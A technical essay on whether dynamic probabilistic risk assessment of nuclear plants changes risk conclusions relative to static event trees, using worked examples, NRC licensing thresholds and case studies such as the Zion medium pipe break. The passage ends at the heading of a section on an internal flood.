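# Whether dynamic probabilistic risk assessment changes risk conclusions enough to justify its cost

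## Static and dynamic risk models, and what counts as a changed conclusion

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a structured way of estimating what can go wrong in a technical system, how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be. Many other countries call it probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). Its best-known use is in nuclear power, where serious accidents are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting them. Farmer proposed the general framework in 1967, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, published the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants in 1975 (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*).

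Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is usually static, meaning that analysts diagram possible accidents in advance and assign probabilities to the branches. Dynamic PRA explicitly models how the plant and the accident develop over time, often by running a physical simulation for each of many scenarios. That can cost far more. Whether it is worth the money depends on whether it changes conclusions about the risk, and "changes" can mean several things.

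### A small static model

An event tree starts from an initiating event, meaning a disturbance to normal operation, and branches on whether each safety function succeeds or fails. Suppose a reactor loses its connection to the electrical grid 0.05 times per year, or once every 20 years on average. Siu and colleagues use that figure as an illustration; the other numbers in this example are fictitious. The plant then depends on its emergency diesel generators. If they fail, batteries power the instruments and some cooling equipment for a while, and the operators must restore grid power before the batteries run down and the core overheats.

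| Emergency power | Grid power back in time | Outcome | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | (does not matter) | Safe | 0.0499 |
| Fails | Yes | Safe | 0.000063 |
| Fails | No | Core damage | 0.000037 |

The probability at the first branch comes from a fault tree, a logic diagram showing which combinations of component failures make a system fail. This plant has two diesels and needs only one. Each diesel fails to start with probability 0.01. If it starts, it fails during a 24-hour run with probability 0.02, or a hazard rate (the chance of failure per hour, given no failure so far) of about 1 in 1,200. Each diesel therefore fails with probability of about 0.03, and both fail independently with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. The tree also includes a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, that disables both at once with probability 0.0011. Adding the two gives a branch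 probability of 0.002.

For the second branch, we assume the operators miss a two-hour limit for restoring grid power with probability 0.37. The conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the probability of core damage given the initiating event, is 0.002 × 0.37, or about 0.00074. Multiplying by the 0.05 losses of grid power per year gives a core damage frequency (CDF) of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, or roughly one such accident in 27,000 years of operation. A real PRA adds up thousands of sequences like this one. It may stop at core damage (Level 1) or continue to the release of radioactive material (Level 2) and its off-site effects (Level 3).

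### Where time enters a static model

The tree has no time axis, but several of its inputs depend on time. "One diesel is enough" is a success criterion, a rule for what equipment must work or what action must be taken, and by when. Engineers normally work out such rules beforehand with physical calculations. The 24 hours a diesel must run is its mission time, and the two hours for restoring the grid is a time limit on the operators.

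Static PRA does account for time. Siu emphasizes this in *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*, a paper written for the NRC's own staff, and notes that conventional models also deal with timing in the growth and suppression of fires and in the course of an accident after core damage. Siu refers readers to a 1988 article by Bley, Buttemer and Stetkar on how conventional models of light water reactors handle the timing of accident sequences. Static models differ from dynamic ones in that analysts settle the timing before they draw the tree.

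Static models need approximations to settle the sequence of events beforehand. The NRC acknowledges two of them in *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, its guide for plant owners who want to change the terms on which it licensed their plant. Analysts sort pipe breaks into size categories and treat every break in a category as the worst one. They also assume that a component that fails while running failed when it was first needed.

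The second assumption matters in the example. If both diesels run for ten hours and then fail, the grid has had twelve hours to come back instead of two. If repair times follow the exponential distribution used below, with a mean of two hours, the chance that power is still missing is about 0.0025 after twelve hours, compared with 0.37 after two. The static tree puts both situations on the same branch. Siu calls such assumptions "game over" assumptions and says they can be good enough for designing a system. But they may also discourage a plant from preparing for the in-between situations, since the model gives no credit for them.

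This shortcut overstates the risk, but others understate it, such as treating two repair jobs as independent when the same few people have to do both. The NRC warns that the approximations can bias a result in either direction. It notes that analysts could measure the bias by adding detail, though this would typically be necessary only when the result is close to a decision boundary.

### What a dynamic model does instead

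A dynamic model calculates how the state of the plant changes over time, including water level, temperature, battery charge, which equipment is running, and what the crew has done. It can therefore omit many success criteria. If a pump delivers half its flow for three hours, the analyst does not have to classify it as a success or a failure. The model uses the reduced flow in its equations, and the analyst checks only at the end whether the fuel became hot enough to count as damaged.

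Most researchers use dynamic event trees. A simulation runs until it reaches an uncertain event, such as whether a valve sticks or when the crew acts, and then splits into branches, each with its own probability. The alternative is to simulate the whole accident many times with randomly drawn failure and action times.

Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment includes methods that take very different amounts of effort. One of the easiest is a formula for the probability that one event happens before another, like the one worked out below. A Markov chain takes only a little more work. It lists the possible states of a system, such as "both diesels running", "one running" and "none running", and the rates of moving between them, and a computer solves a small one almost instantly. A short event simulation draws random times for failures and repairs and tracks their order. Siu describes one that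 McIntyre and Siu published in 1986 for the Three Mile Island Unit 1 plant. It covered two diesels, random failures while running, batteries that begin to drain only after the associated diesel fails, and crews working on the diesels and the grid connection in parallel. The engineer who built it knew the plant's electrical system but had little previous experience of simulation, and Siu reports that the work was fairly straightforward.

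Simulator-coupled dynamic PRA is among the most resource-intensive approaches. For each scenario, it runs a detailed computer code, such as MELCOR or MAAP, that models the flow of water, steam and heat in the reactor, sometimes with a model of the operators' decisions attached. When Siu wrote, universities and national laboratories were still developing these tools.

Siu complains that people in the field hear "dynamic" and think "complicated". The complaint is fair, since a dynamic model can be as simple as a Markov chain. Skeptics therefore cannot dismiss every dynamic model as too expensive. Nor does a result that a Markov chain would have produced support the case for simulator-coupled analysis.

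### Time required against time available

The second branch of the example is a race. Write T_R for the time required to restore power and T_A for the time available before core damage becomes unavoidable. The operators fail if T_R is longer than T_A. If the two times are independent,

P(T_R > T_A) = ∫₀^∞ f(t) G(t) dt,

where f is the probability density of the time required and G(t) is the probability that the time available is less than t. According to Siu, a typical PRA uses a full distribution for the time required but a single estimate for the time available. The integral then collapses to the chance that the job takes longer than that one figure.

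In this example, the time required is exponentially distributed with a mean of 2 hours, so the chance of still being without power after t hours is e^(−t/2). The time available is either 2 hours or 6 hours, with equal probability. The difference could depend on whether the crew promptly disconnects non-essential equipment to make the batteries last longer. The last column gives the small plant's CDF for each answer, with everything else unchanged.

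| Treatment of the time available | Calculation | Probability of failure | CDF per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values, weighted equally | ½e⁻¹ + ½e⁻³ | 0.209 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The average, 4 hours | e⁻² | 0.135 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The cautious value, 2 hours | e⁻¹ | 0.368 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

The first row gives the correct answer under these assumptions. Using the average gives a result about a third too low, and using the cautious value gives one about three quarters too high. A static shortcut can therefore err in either direction, depending on how the analyst chose the single number.

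Why does the average come out low? Compared with a 4-hour window, a 2-hour window raises the failure probability by 0.233, while a 6-hour window lowers it by only 0.086. The short windows do more harm than the long ones do good, and averaging the windows first hides that. (This holds for exponential repair times. If repairs usually take some typical time, and every window is shorter than that time, averaging can err the other way.)

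A static event tree with one more branch, for whether the crew disconnected the equipment promptly, would have produced exactly 0.209 without any simulation. Siu prints a similar tree for a boiling water reactor that loses grid power in bad weather, with four different time windows depending on what has gone right so far. As Siu notes, using four windows is a discretization, which means replacing a continuous quantity with a few representative values.

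The problem is harder when the repair time and the window depend on each other. Suppose severe and mild weather are equally likely. In severe storms, repairs take 3 hours on average and the window is 2 hours, while in mild weather repairs take 1 hour on average and the window is 6. The average repair still takes 2 hours and the average window is still 4, but the failure probability is now 0.258. An analyst who had the right distribution for each time but assumed independence would get 0.197. Adding a branch to the tree for the weather also corrects this error. A few extra branches are no longer enough when the window shifts continuously with each thing the crew does and each job takes people away from the others. The number of branches then becomes very large, and following the accident through time may be a simpler way to describe it. The case that dynamic PRA, in some form, is necessary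 is strongest in these situations.

### A number, a ranking or a decision

In the least demanding sense, a dynamic study changes a conclusion if it yields a different number. In the example, replacing the average window with the two actual windows raises the CDF from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. Siu and colleagues give a hypothetical plant whose CDF has a 90 percent chance of lying between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, and even a factor of five looks modest against that hundredfold range. Such a factor can still matter, because the range reflects uncertainty about quantities such as failure rates, whereas a badly chosen time limit shifts the whole range up or down. The mean shifts too, and the NRC starts by comparing the mean with its thresholds.

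A different ranking is more useful to know about, because owners and regulators use rankings to decide what to inspect, repair and train for. Suppose small pipe breaks contribute 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ to the same plant's CDF. Loss of grid power then ranks second with the averaged window but first with the correct calculation. A 50 percent shift was enough to change the order because the two contributions were close. If pipe breaks had contributed 10⁻⁴, even a 500 percent shift would not have been enough. The NRC singles out measures of relative importance as particularly exposed to this problem, because a PRA usually treats its minor contributors more crudely and more cautiously than its major ones.

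Then there are decisions. Regulatory Guide 1.174 gives numerical thresholds for requests to change a plant's licensing basis. The NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, a list of guides last updated in February 2026, has Revision 3, from January 2018, as the current version. The thresholds apply chiefly to the increase in CDF that the change would cause:

- Below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, the NRC considers the request without requiring a calculation of total CDF, though signs that the total is considerably above 10⁻⁴ would turn attention to reducing it.
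- Between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the NRC considers the request only if the owner can reasonably show that total CDF is below 10⁻⁴.
- Above 10⁻⁵, the NRC would not normally consider the request.

A parallel set of limits, ten times lower, applies to the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material.

Now let a static model underestimate the increase by a factor of five.

| Static estimate of the increase | Five times that | Consequence under the guide |
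|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | None |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | The owner must now show that total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ |
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | The NRC would not normally consider the request |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | None; the request was already above the upper limit |

The same factor of five changes the conclusion in the middle rows but not in the outer ones. A fivefold error in a single contributor also has a proportionally smaller effect on the total. If one kind of accident contributes 10⁻⁶ to a total CDF of 5 × 10⁻⁵, multiplying that contribution by five raises the total by 8 percent.

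Much smaller errors can change the conclusion if the estimate is close enough to a threshold. Suppose the owner of the small plant wants longer maintenance outages for the diesels, which would raise the probability of losing emergency power from 0.0020 to 0.0032. With the averaged window, the increase in CDF is 8.1 × 10⁻⁶, inside the middle band. The correct calculation gives 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, which is above the band, so the request is unlikely to be approved. The cautious two-hour window overestimates the increase at 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ but leads to the same conclusion as the correct calculation.

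The NRC calls the thresholds indicative, so they should not be applied too mechanically. The NRC reviews a request more closely as the estimate nears a boundary, and it weighs the PRA together with safety margins and defense in depth, the principle that safety should not rest on any single barrier. An estimate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ is therefore more likely to lead to questions than to an automatic refusal.

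The limits are stricter where owners approve their own changes, since the guide does not let them treat the guidelines as met once the calculated risk exceeds them. A proposed rule would use such limits more. *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a July letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), reviewed a plan under which owners could make some plant changes without prior approval if the increase in CDF stayed below 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year and total CDF below 10⁻⁴. An increase of 2 × 10⁻⁷ would qualify, but one of 10⁻⁶ would not. The plan was apparently still pending on 28 October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalized under the executive order behind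 both.

### Four questions for any comparison

When analysts apply both methods to the same problem and get different answers, we need to know what changed, why it changed, how much it cost to find the change, and whether a refined static model would have found it too.

The easiest question to get wrong is why the conclusion changed. A dynamic study may use a different reactor code from the static one, newer failure data, or twenty sizes of pipe break where the static study had three. Any of these differences can change the result, but none comes from modeling the dynamics. Cost includes the labor of building and checking the model as well as computer time, and Siu expects the more elaborate models to be hard for a regulator to review.

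Analysts should test a refined static model before concluding that they need a simulator. The refinement might be more time windows, more size categories, a better success criterion, or a branch for a condition that affects two events at once. By that standard, the race between two times does not justify a simulator, because the error came from using one time window in place of two, and adding one branch to the tree corrects it. This holds even though the correction changed the number, reversed a ranking and could have altered a decision.

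## A medium pipe break at the Zion plant: a fivefold difference in estimated risk

The Zion plant in Illinois, now closed, had pressurized water reactors, in which water circulates through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe in that circuit breaks and water escapes, and the core overheats unless pumps replace the lost water. Researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland compared a static PRA with a simulator-coupled dynamic one for a medium-sized break, between 2 and 8 inches across. Zion had already been the test plant for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Task Group on Safety Margin Applications and Assessment (SM2A)*, which studied a hypothetical 10 percent increase in the plant's power.

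### Why no single break is the worst case

When the pipe breaks, automatic systems shut the reactor down and start injecting water. Zion had four pumps that could inject at high pressure and two that worked only at low pressure. As water escapes, the pressure in the circuit falls. At about 40 bar, tanks called accumulators begin to empty into the circuit, and at about 15 bar the low-pressure pumps can start injecting, according to Karanki (2020), in *Integrated Deterministic and Probabilistic Safety Assessment*. All the pumps draw on one storage tank. When the tank runs low, an alarm sounds, and the crew has to stop the pumps, connect them to the water collected in a sump at the bottom of the containment building, and restart them before the tank is empty. Engineers call this the switch to recirculation.

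A larger break loses water faster, but it also lowers the pressure sooner, so the low-pressure pumps can help earlier. A smaller break loses water more slowly, but the pressure stays too high for those pumps to inject water. If the high-pressure pumps have failed, the crew must then lower the pressure by cooling the reactor rapidly through the steam generators. The size of the break and the number of pumps running also determine how soon the storage tank runs low, and therefore when the alarm sounds.

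Static analysts usually take their success criteria and time limits from the worst case to be conservative. Here, the break size that is worst for one action may not be worst for another. An analyst who picks one representative size may miss a difficulty that arises only at other sizes, such as the need for rapid cooling. Karanki mentions that an analyst could instead combine the hardest requirement from every size, but the result is needlessly pessimistic and matches no break that could occur.

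Using a representative break of 6 inches instead of 7 changes the estimated CDF for the same plant by an order of magnitude, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *Assessing safety margins in Medium Loss of Coolant Accidents using dynamic-probabilistic modelling*, a 2016 summary of the work. Analysts also cannot assume that a choice that looks cautious will overestimate risk. In *A dynamic event tree informed approach to probabilistic accident sequence modeling*, Karanki, Kim and Dang (2015) found that worst-case assumptions of this kind sometimes gave risk estimates that were too low.

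### A thousand sequences in place of seven

Karanki sets out three ways of estimating the CDF from medium breaks at Zion.

| Model | Accident sequences | CDF relative to the dynamic model |
|---|---|---|
| Static, every break treated as 7 inches | about 7 | 14 |
| Static, three ranges of break size | about 30 | almost 5 |
| Dynamic, every simulated sequence counted | about 1,000 | 1 |

The fivefold difference is between the last two rows. *Quantification of Dynamic Event Trees* (Karanki and Dang, 2016) compares the two models, and the Paul Scherrer Institute gives the results as 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year for the static model and 6 × 10⁻⁷ for the dynamic one. The static model was already fairly good. Its builders had divided the breaks into three ranges (2 to 4.5 inches, 4.5 to 6.5, and 6.5 to 8) and taken the time limits for each range from dynamic simulations. Its estimate was nearly two thirds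 lower than the one based on a single 7-inch break, though it was still an ordinary event tree.

The remaining factor of five comes from the way the event trees group break sizes and pump combinations. The reactor code can't explain it, because both calculations used the same simulator and the same models of the plant. The event tree for each range has a branch for whether the crew switches to recirculation in time. That branch needs a single time limit for all the break sizes and pump combinations it covers, whereas the dynamic model does not. The analysts used the shortest limit, so a crew that exceeded it counts as failing even if it would have had more time.

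The change in estimated risk came from the treatment of time, and this comparison isolates that cause more cleanly than most. It is less informative about cost because the three-range static model also took its time limits from the simulator, so an owner who wanted the static model would have had to pay for many of the same simulations.

The two models also differ on which break sizes are most dangerous. In the static model, the larger breaks have the highest conditional core damage probability, followed by the smallest ones. In the dynamic model, the probability is much the same for all sizes. This difference has a limited effect on the total because small breaks are so much more common. The institute's researchers used estimated frequencies of 2.59 × 10⁻⁴ per year for breaks of 2 to 4.5 inches and 1.98 × 10⁻⁶ per year for breaks of 6.5 to 8 inches, a ratio of about 130. If the conditional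 probabilities are about equal, the smallest size range accounts for about 96 percent of the CDF from medium breaks.

A plant owner could more readily use a ranking of individual failures, and Karanki reports one based on Fussell-Vesely importance, which is roughly the share of the total risk that comes from accidents involving a given failure. In both static models, the crew's failure to switch to recirculation far outranks everything else. In the dynamic model, the loss of all the low-pressure pumps from a shared cause is about as important as the crew's failure. The static models had exaggerated the chance that the crew would be late, which made equipment failures look unimportant by comparison. A cautious assumption about one failure can therefore mislead an owner about the importance of others, even where it errs on the safe side for the total risk.

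### How the crew's response enters the simulation

Dynamic models also contain simplifications. Dang and Karanki (2014), in *Modeling Operator Actions in Integrated Deterministic-Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, examined one of them using the same accident at the same plant. They coupled the reactor code TRACE to a program that generates the dynamic event tree. They left out the largest range of breaks because the two smaller ranges were enough to show the effect.

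In their simple model, the crew starts deciding on the switch when the storage tank's low-level alarm sounds. The decision time follows a lognormal distribution, which is skewed toward long times, with a median of 6 minutes. One crew in twenty decides within 3 minutes, and nineteen in twenty decide within 12. Carrying out the decision takes another 6 minutes and fails with probability 0.001. The researchers neglected the chance that the crew misses the alarm.

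This distribution implies that 99 crews in 100 decide within about 16 minutes, 999 in 1,000 within about 22, and 9,999 in 10,000 within about 29. At this slow end, an assumed time limit that is six or seven minutes too short raises the estimated probability of a late decision about tenfold, which shows how the static model's shortest-window rule could inflate its estimate so much.

A simulator cannot start a branch at every possible moment, so Dang and Karanki divided the range of decision times into intervals and simulated one response for each, at the latest time in the interval. The final branch represents a crew that never makes the switch. Its probability includes decisions made after the last interval, failures to carry out the decision, and equipment failures. Using more intervals represents the timing more precisely but increases the number of branches. With seven branches per action,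 two actions produce 49 combinations, before counting the ways pumps can fail.

The dynamic estimate also depends on conventional reliability modeling. Dang and Karanki used the simulations to find which sequences ended in core damage, then modeled those sequences in a PRA to obtain their frequencies. They used a PRA for the frequencies because the pumps share power supplies and can fail from common causes, and dynamic event trees do not handle such dependencies easily.

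### Five ways to divide the same response time

The researchers kept the accident, the crew and the failure data the same and changed only the boundaries between intervals. The table gives those boundaries as percentiles of the decision time. For example, the 95th percentile is the time by which 95 percent of crews have decided. Model E, with the most intervals, is the reference.

| Model | Interval boundaries (percentiles) | CDF, 2 to 4.5 inches | Multiple of reference | CDF, 4.5 to 6.5 inches | Multiple of reference |
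|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 50, 95 | 1.38 × 10⁻⁵ | 23.5 | 4.04 × 10⁻⁷ | 16.7 |
| B | 50, 95, 99 | 3.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 | 9.39 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.9 |
| C | 50, 95, 99.9 | 8.28 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 | 2.42 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 |
| D | 50, 95, 99.99 | 5.89 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 | 4.04 × 10⁻⁷ | 16.7 |
| E | 5, 50, 95, 99, 99.9, 99.99 | 5.89 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 2.42 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |

Model A represents the slowest crews most coarsely. Its last boundary is the 95th percentile, so it counts the slowest 5 percent of crews as never acting. In the simulations, nearly all of these crews would have acted a few minutes after that boundary and saved the core. Moving the last boundary to a higher percentile corrects this, and for the smaller breaks the estimated risk falls steadily from Model A to Model D.

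For the larger breaks, the estimated probability of core damage falls from model A to model C, then jumps back up in model D. This happens because model D represents every response between the 95th and 99.99th percentiles by the slowest one, in which the crew takes about 29 minutes to decide and 6 to act, finishing 35 minutes after the alarm. In a smaller break, 35 minutes is normally soon enough, so model D counts the whole interval as a success and matches the reference. In a break of 4.5 to 6.5 inches, 35 minutes is too late, so model D assigns the whole interval, with a probability of 0.0499, to core damage. But almost all the crews in that interval would have finished within 28 minutes (the 99.9th percentile), which is still soon enough when most of the pumps are working.

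The breakdown of contributors in Dang and Karanki's paper confirms this explanation. Of model D's 4.04 × 10⁻⁷ per year for the larger breaks, 3.77 × 10⁻⁷ comes from one sequence, in which every pump works and the crew's response falls in that interval. Models A and D give exactly the same answer for these breaks because the total probability of crew failure is 0.05 in both. In model A, this is the probability that the crew never acts. Model D splits it into 0.0499 for acting too late and 0.0001 for never acting.

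Model C avoids the problem because its latest simulated response still succeeds. Based on this case, Dang and Karanki recommend Model C's boundaries. As a general rule, they also recommend setting the last boundary late enough that the probability of the crew never responding is comparable to the probability that the execution or the equipment fails. Setting it even later gains little, because those other failures dominate the branch, and it increases the risk that the latest simulated response comes too late. This rule is difficult to apply because analysts need some idea of how long the crew has before they can choose the boundaries, and finding that out was one reason for running the simulation.

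### A tank with a known answer

The reference at Zion is also a set of intervals, so it could be somewhat wrong. The error should be small for the larger breaks. The true limit in the main sequences lies between 28 and 35 minutes, and model E treats everyone slower than 28 minutes as too late, so its estimate could be at most about 40 percent too high. A more direct test requires a problem with an exact solution, and the same institute published one that year.

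*Uncertainty Propagation in Dynamic Event Trees* (Karanki, Dang and MacMillan, 2014) analyzes a tank that drains through an open valve. The water starts at about 10 meters, and an operator must close the valve before the level falls to 2 meters. With typical values, the water takes about 25 minutes to fall that far. The operator's response time has a median of 6 minutes and a spread similar to that in the Zion study. As in the earlier diesel example, failure occurs when the time required exceeds the time available. Numerical integration gives a failure probability of 5.98 × 10⁻⁴.

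A dynamic event tree with boundaries at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles overestimated that figure by a factor of 83.9. Adding a fourth boundary reduced the factor to 17 when it was placed at the 99th percentile and to 1.98 at the 99.9th, but made no difference at the 99.99th. The pattern and its cause are the same as at Zion, since 25 minutes falls between the 99.9th and 99.99th percentiles of the response time. With twenty branches, most of them at the slow end, the error fell to 7 percent.

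For real plants, where no exact answer exists, Karanki and colleagues advise adding branches in steps until the estimate stops changing substantially. In their own table, however, adding a boundary at the 99.99th percentile to the three-boundary version leaves the estimate at 5.02 × 10⁻², which is still 84 times too high. An analyst who followed the advice too literally might conclude that the estimate had converged. It would be safer to check where the simulated outcomes change from success to failure and add boundaries there.

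Analysts can also draw response times at random instead of dividing them into intervals. *A comparison of dynamic event tree methods* (2018) tests both approaches on a simulated chemical reactor, chosen because it is much quicker to simulate than a nuclear plant. With sampling, the analyst doesn't have to choose interval boundaries, but every sample requires its own event tree, so the analyst still has to trade accuracy against computing time.

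### A larger effect than the change of method

Switching from the static model to the dynamic one lowered the estimated CDF by a factor of five. Within the dynamic method, switching from model A to the reference lowered the estimate for the smaller breaks by a factor of 23.5. Model B's estimates for its two ranges of breaks add up to 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per year, about the same as the static estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, though the static figure also covers the largest breaks, so the match is only approximate. A team that used model B's boundaries could therefore have run all the simulations and reported that dynamic modeling made almost no difference.

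Model A may be too crude for a fair comparison. Dang and Karanki consider it suitable mainly for qualitative work, though earlier dynamic studies had used it. Model D is harder to dismiss because it looks more careful than model C, yet its estimate for the larger breaks is 16.7 times too high. Because those breaks are rare, its total across both ranges is only about 1.6 times the reference.

The method represents each interval by the latest response in it. Because acting later does not help in this accident, this can overestimate the risk but not underestimate it. Coarse intervals therefore could not have produced the fivefold reduction, though they could have hidden it. If a dynamic study of this kind finds a higher risk than the static one did, the intervals are among the first things to check, because they could have caused the increase.

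Timing also accounts for little of the remaining risk in the reference result. In the leading sequence for the smaller breaks, the probability that recirculation is not established is 0.00165. Of this, 0.001 is the assumed chance that the crew fails to carry out the switch correctly, about 0.00055 is equipment failure, and the remaining 0.0001 is the chance that the crew decides too slowly. Once the simulator has established that 35 minutes is soon enough, a short hand calculation comes within about 5 percent of the dynamic result. Timing was critical in some simulated combinations. With only one high-pressure pump working, even a crew with the median response is too late in some of the larger breaks, but that combination is so unlikely that it contributes only about 10⁻¹¹ per year.

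### Whether the difference would alter a decision

The Zion plant had closed, so nobody had to make a decision about it based on these studies. Dang and Karanki chose equipment models for illustration and assumed some of the failure data. They state that their CDFs do not represent the risk of an actual plant. Karanki and Dang likewise describe their comparison as case-specific. The ratio between the two methods' CDFs is more informative than either CDF alone, but it also depends on assumptions such as the 6-minute median.

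The scale of these numbers can still be compared with a fuller analysis of the real plant, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of core damage frequency*, which put Zion's mean CDF from internal causes at 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, with a range from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 8.4 × 10⁻⁴. About 85 percent of the mean came from leaks through the seals of the reactor coolant pumps. Reducing the contribution of medium pipe breaks from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 6 × 10⁻⁷ would have lowered the mean by 0.7 percent, or the bottom of the range by about 2 percent. Anyone trying to make Zion safer would have started with the pump seals, whichever method they used for pipe breaks.

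The same reduction would matter more at a plant with a lower total. If the total were 10⁻⁵ per year, the reduction would cut it by almost a quarter. But smaller totals deserve less confidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perspectives and Uses*, part of a risk study of five plants that included Zion, advises caution with CDFs below 10⁻⁵ because a PRA may leave out some kinds of accident. A more accurate model of medium pipe breaks would not correct those omissions.

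The factor of five could have mattered most in a request to change the plant, such as the power increase in the original pilot project. Suppose the change raised the risk from medium breaks by half and affected nothing else. The static model would give an increase of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, above the NRC's 10⁻⁶ threshold, while the dynamic model would give 3 × 10⁻⁷, below it. If the change raised the risk by only a tenth, both estimates would fall below the threshold.

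The importance ranking could have affected even a decision that did not depend on a threshold. An owner using the static results would have concentrated on training crews to switch to recirculation. The dynamic results would have given the owner as much reason to look for causes that could disable both low-pressure pumps at once, such as a maintenance error repeated on each, as to train crews.

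## A small pipe break, a tube rupture and an internal flood: dynamics or finer detail?

At Zion, the fivefold difference came from the treatment of time. More often, a team that builds a dynamic model also adds detail, such as extra crew actions or chances to recover. An ordinary event tree could include much of that detail, and Choi and Kim (2025) argue in *A Comparative Analysis of Dynamic and Conventional PSA Methods* that it could represent the timing too.

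### Two late actions after a 2-inch break

Choi and Kim studied a 2-inch break in a pipe that returns cooled water to the reactor. The crew has to start high-pressure injection and open the atmospheric dump valves, which cool the reactor circuit by releasing steam from the steam generators. The later injection starts, the sooner the valves have to open. Choi and Kim used a reactor code, MARS-KS, to find these time limits.

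| Injection starts after | Valves must open within |
|---|---|
| 0 to 10 minutes | 49.6 minutes |
| 10 to 20 minutes | 32.2 minutes |
| 20 to 30 minutes | 23.7 minutes |
| 30 to 40 minutes | 19.2 minutes |
| 40 to 48 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| More than 48 minutes | Too late, whatever the valves do |

The dynamic event tree shows this table as branches and has eleven sequences. Both action times follow lognormal distributions, with medians of about 29 minutes for injection and 38 minutes for the valves. The tree gives a CCDP of 3.688 × 10⁻⁴.

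For the static version, Choi and Kim replaced the steps with a smooth curve. They tried linear, quadratic, exponential and logarithmic functions and kept the logarithmic one, which fitted the simulated limits best:

y = a − b ln(x),

where x is the time at which injection starts and y is the latest safe time for the valves. The crew fails if its actual valve time Y lies above the curve, which has probability

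P(Y > a − b ln X) = ∬ f_X(x) f_Y(y) dx dy, taken over the region y > a − b ln x.

This again compares the time required with the time available, except that the time available now depends on what the crew did earlier. The integral is about 0.626. Choi and Kim entered this value in the fault tree for the valves, in an event tree with only three sequences, and obtained a CCDP of 3.725 × 10⁻⁴. The two methods' results differ by 1 percent.

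The agreement is less surprising than it looks. As Choi and Kim point out, the "dynamic" model they copied from earlier work only divides the action times into blocks. Their static model is finer because it treats both times as continuous. They showed that an integral can replace a tree with ten-minute steps, but they did not test a model in which the crew reacts to what the plant is doing. Multiplying the two densities also assumes that a crew that is slow to start injection is no more likely to be slow with the valves. Both models appear to share that assumption, so their agreement is not evidence for it.

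The static model also needed the simulator. Choi and Kim say it takes less computational effort, but they fitted the curve to MARS-KS results, as any analyst would have to. The saving comes from managing three sequences instead of eleven.

The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. In its drawing of the static tree, the two core damage sequences have values of 4.390 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.650 × 10⁻⁵, which add up to 4.755 × 10⁻⁴, 28 percent more than the reported total. Choi and Kim also do not explain how a failure probability of 0.626 becomes a CCDP more than a thousand times smaller. Presumably another factor enters, such as the chance that automatic injection fails and the crew has to take over. It seems safer to conclude that the methods agree to within about 30 percent than to within 1 percent, which is still close compared with a factor of five. But Choi and Kim give no result for an unrefined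 static tree, so the size of the error that the refinement removed is unknown.

### A tube rupture in which the timing did not matter

A steam generator carries hot reactor water through thin tubes to boil a separate supply of water around them. If a tube ruptures, reactor water leaks into the steam system. This happened at a Korean plant about 17 hours after the reactor shut down, while the crew was cooling it. In *Application of Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assessment Approach for Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis*, Lee, Kim and Heo (2017) applied precursor analysis to the event, which means they estimated how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong.

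Lee and colleagues took six crew actions from the plant's record, including isolating the damaged steam generator 13 minutes after the rupture, starting injection at 16 minutes, and opening and then closing a bypass valve on the damaged generator's steam line. They gave each action time a distribution around the recorded time, with a standard deviation of 10 percent. They then simulated 30 cases, varying the action times and which actions were left out, and the core overheated in 18 of them.

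The dynamic CCDP was 1.759 × 10⁻⁴, about 13 times lower than the static model's 2.261 × 10⁻³. Both figures exceed the 10⁻⁶ threshold for a precursor. Lee and colleagues also report that the event moves from red to white on the NRC's color scale for safety significance. That would be a large change, but it is hard to follow, because both figures are above 10⁻⁴, where red begins on the scale the NRC uses for inspection findings.

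Perhaps none of the factor of 13 comes from modeling time. The static figure came from an earlier study, in which analysts adapted a model of a plant at full power. That model gave no credit for the crew actions that brought the accident under control. The dynamic model gave credit for those actions but left out failures of the safety systems, which the static model included. Both differences lower the dynamic estimate relative to the static one.

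The simulations suggest that timing had little to do with it. Whenever the crew carried out all six actions, the core survived, at every combination of times simulated. In the seven cases whose times the paper lists, the crew isolated the damaged generator 11 to 19 minutes after the rupture. The outcome depended on whether the crew took the actions at all. If nobody closed the bypass valve, for instance, reactor water kept draining through it and the core overheated even with injection running. An event tree can represent this with a yes-or-no branch for each action. The simulator was still useful for showing that delays of this size were harmless, but the timing distributions were too narrow to show what would have happened with a much slower crew.

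### A flood with two extra chances to recover

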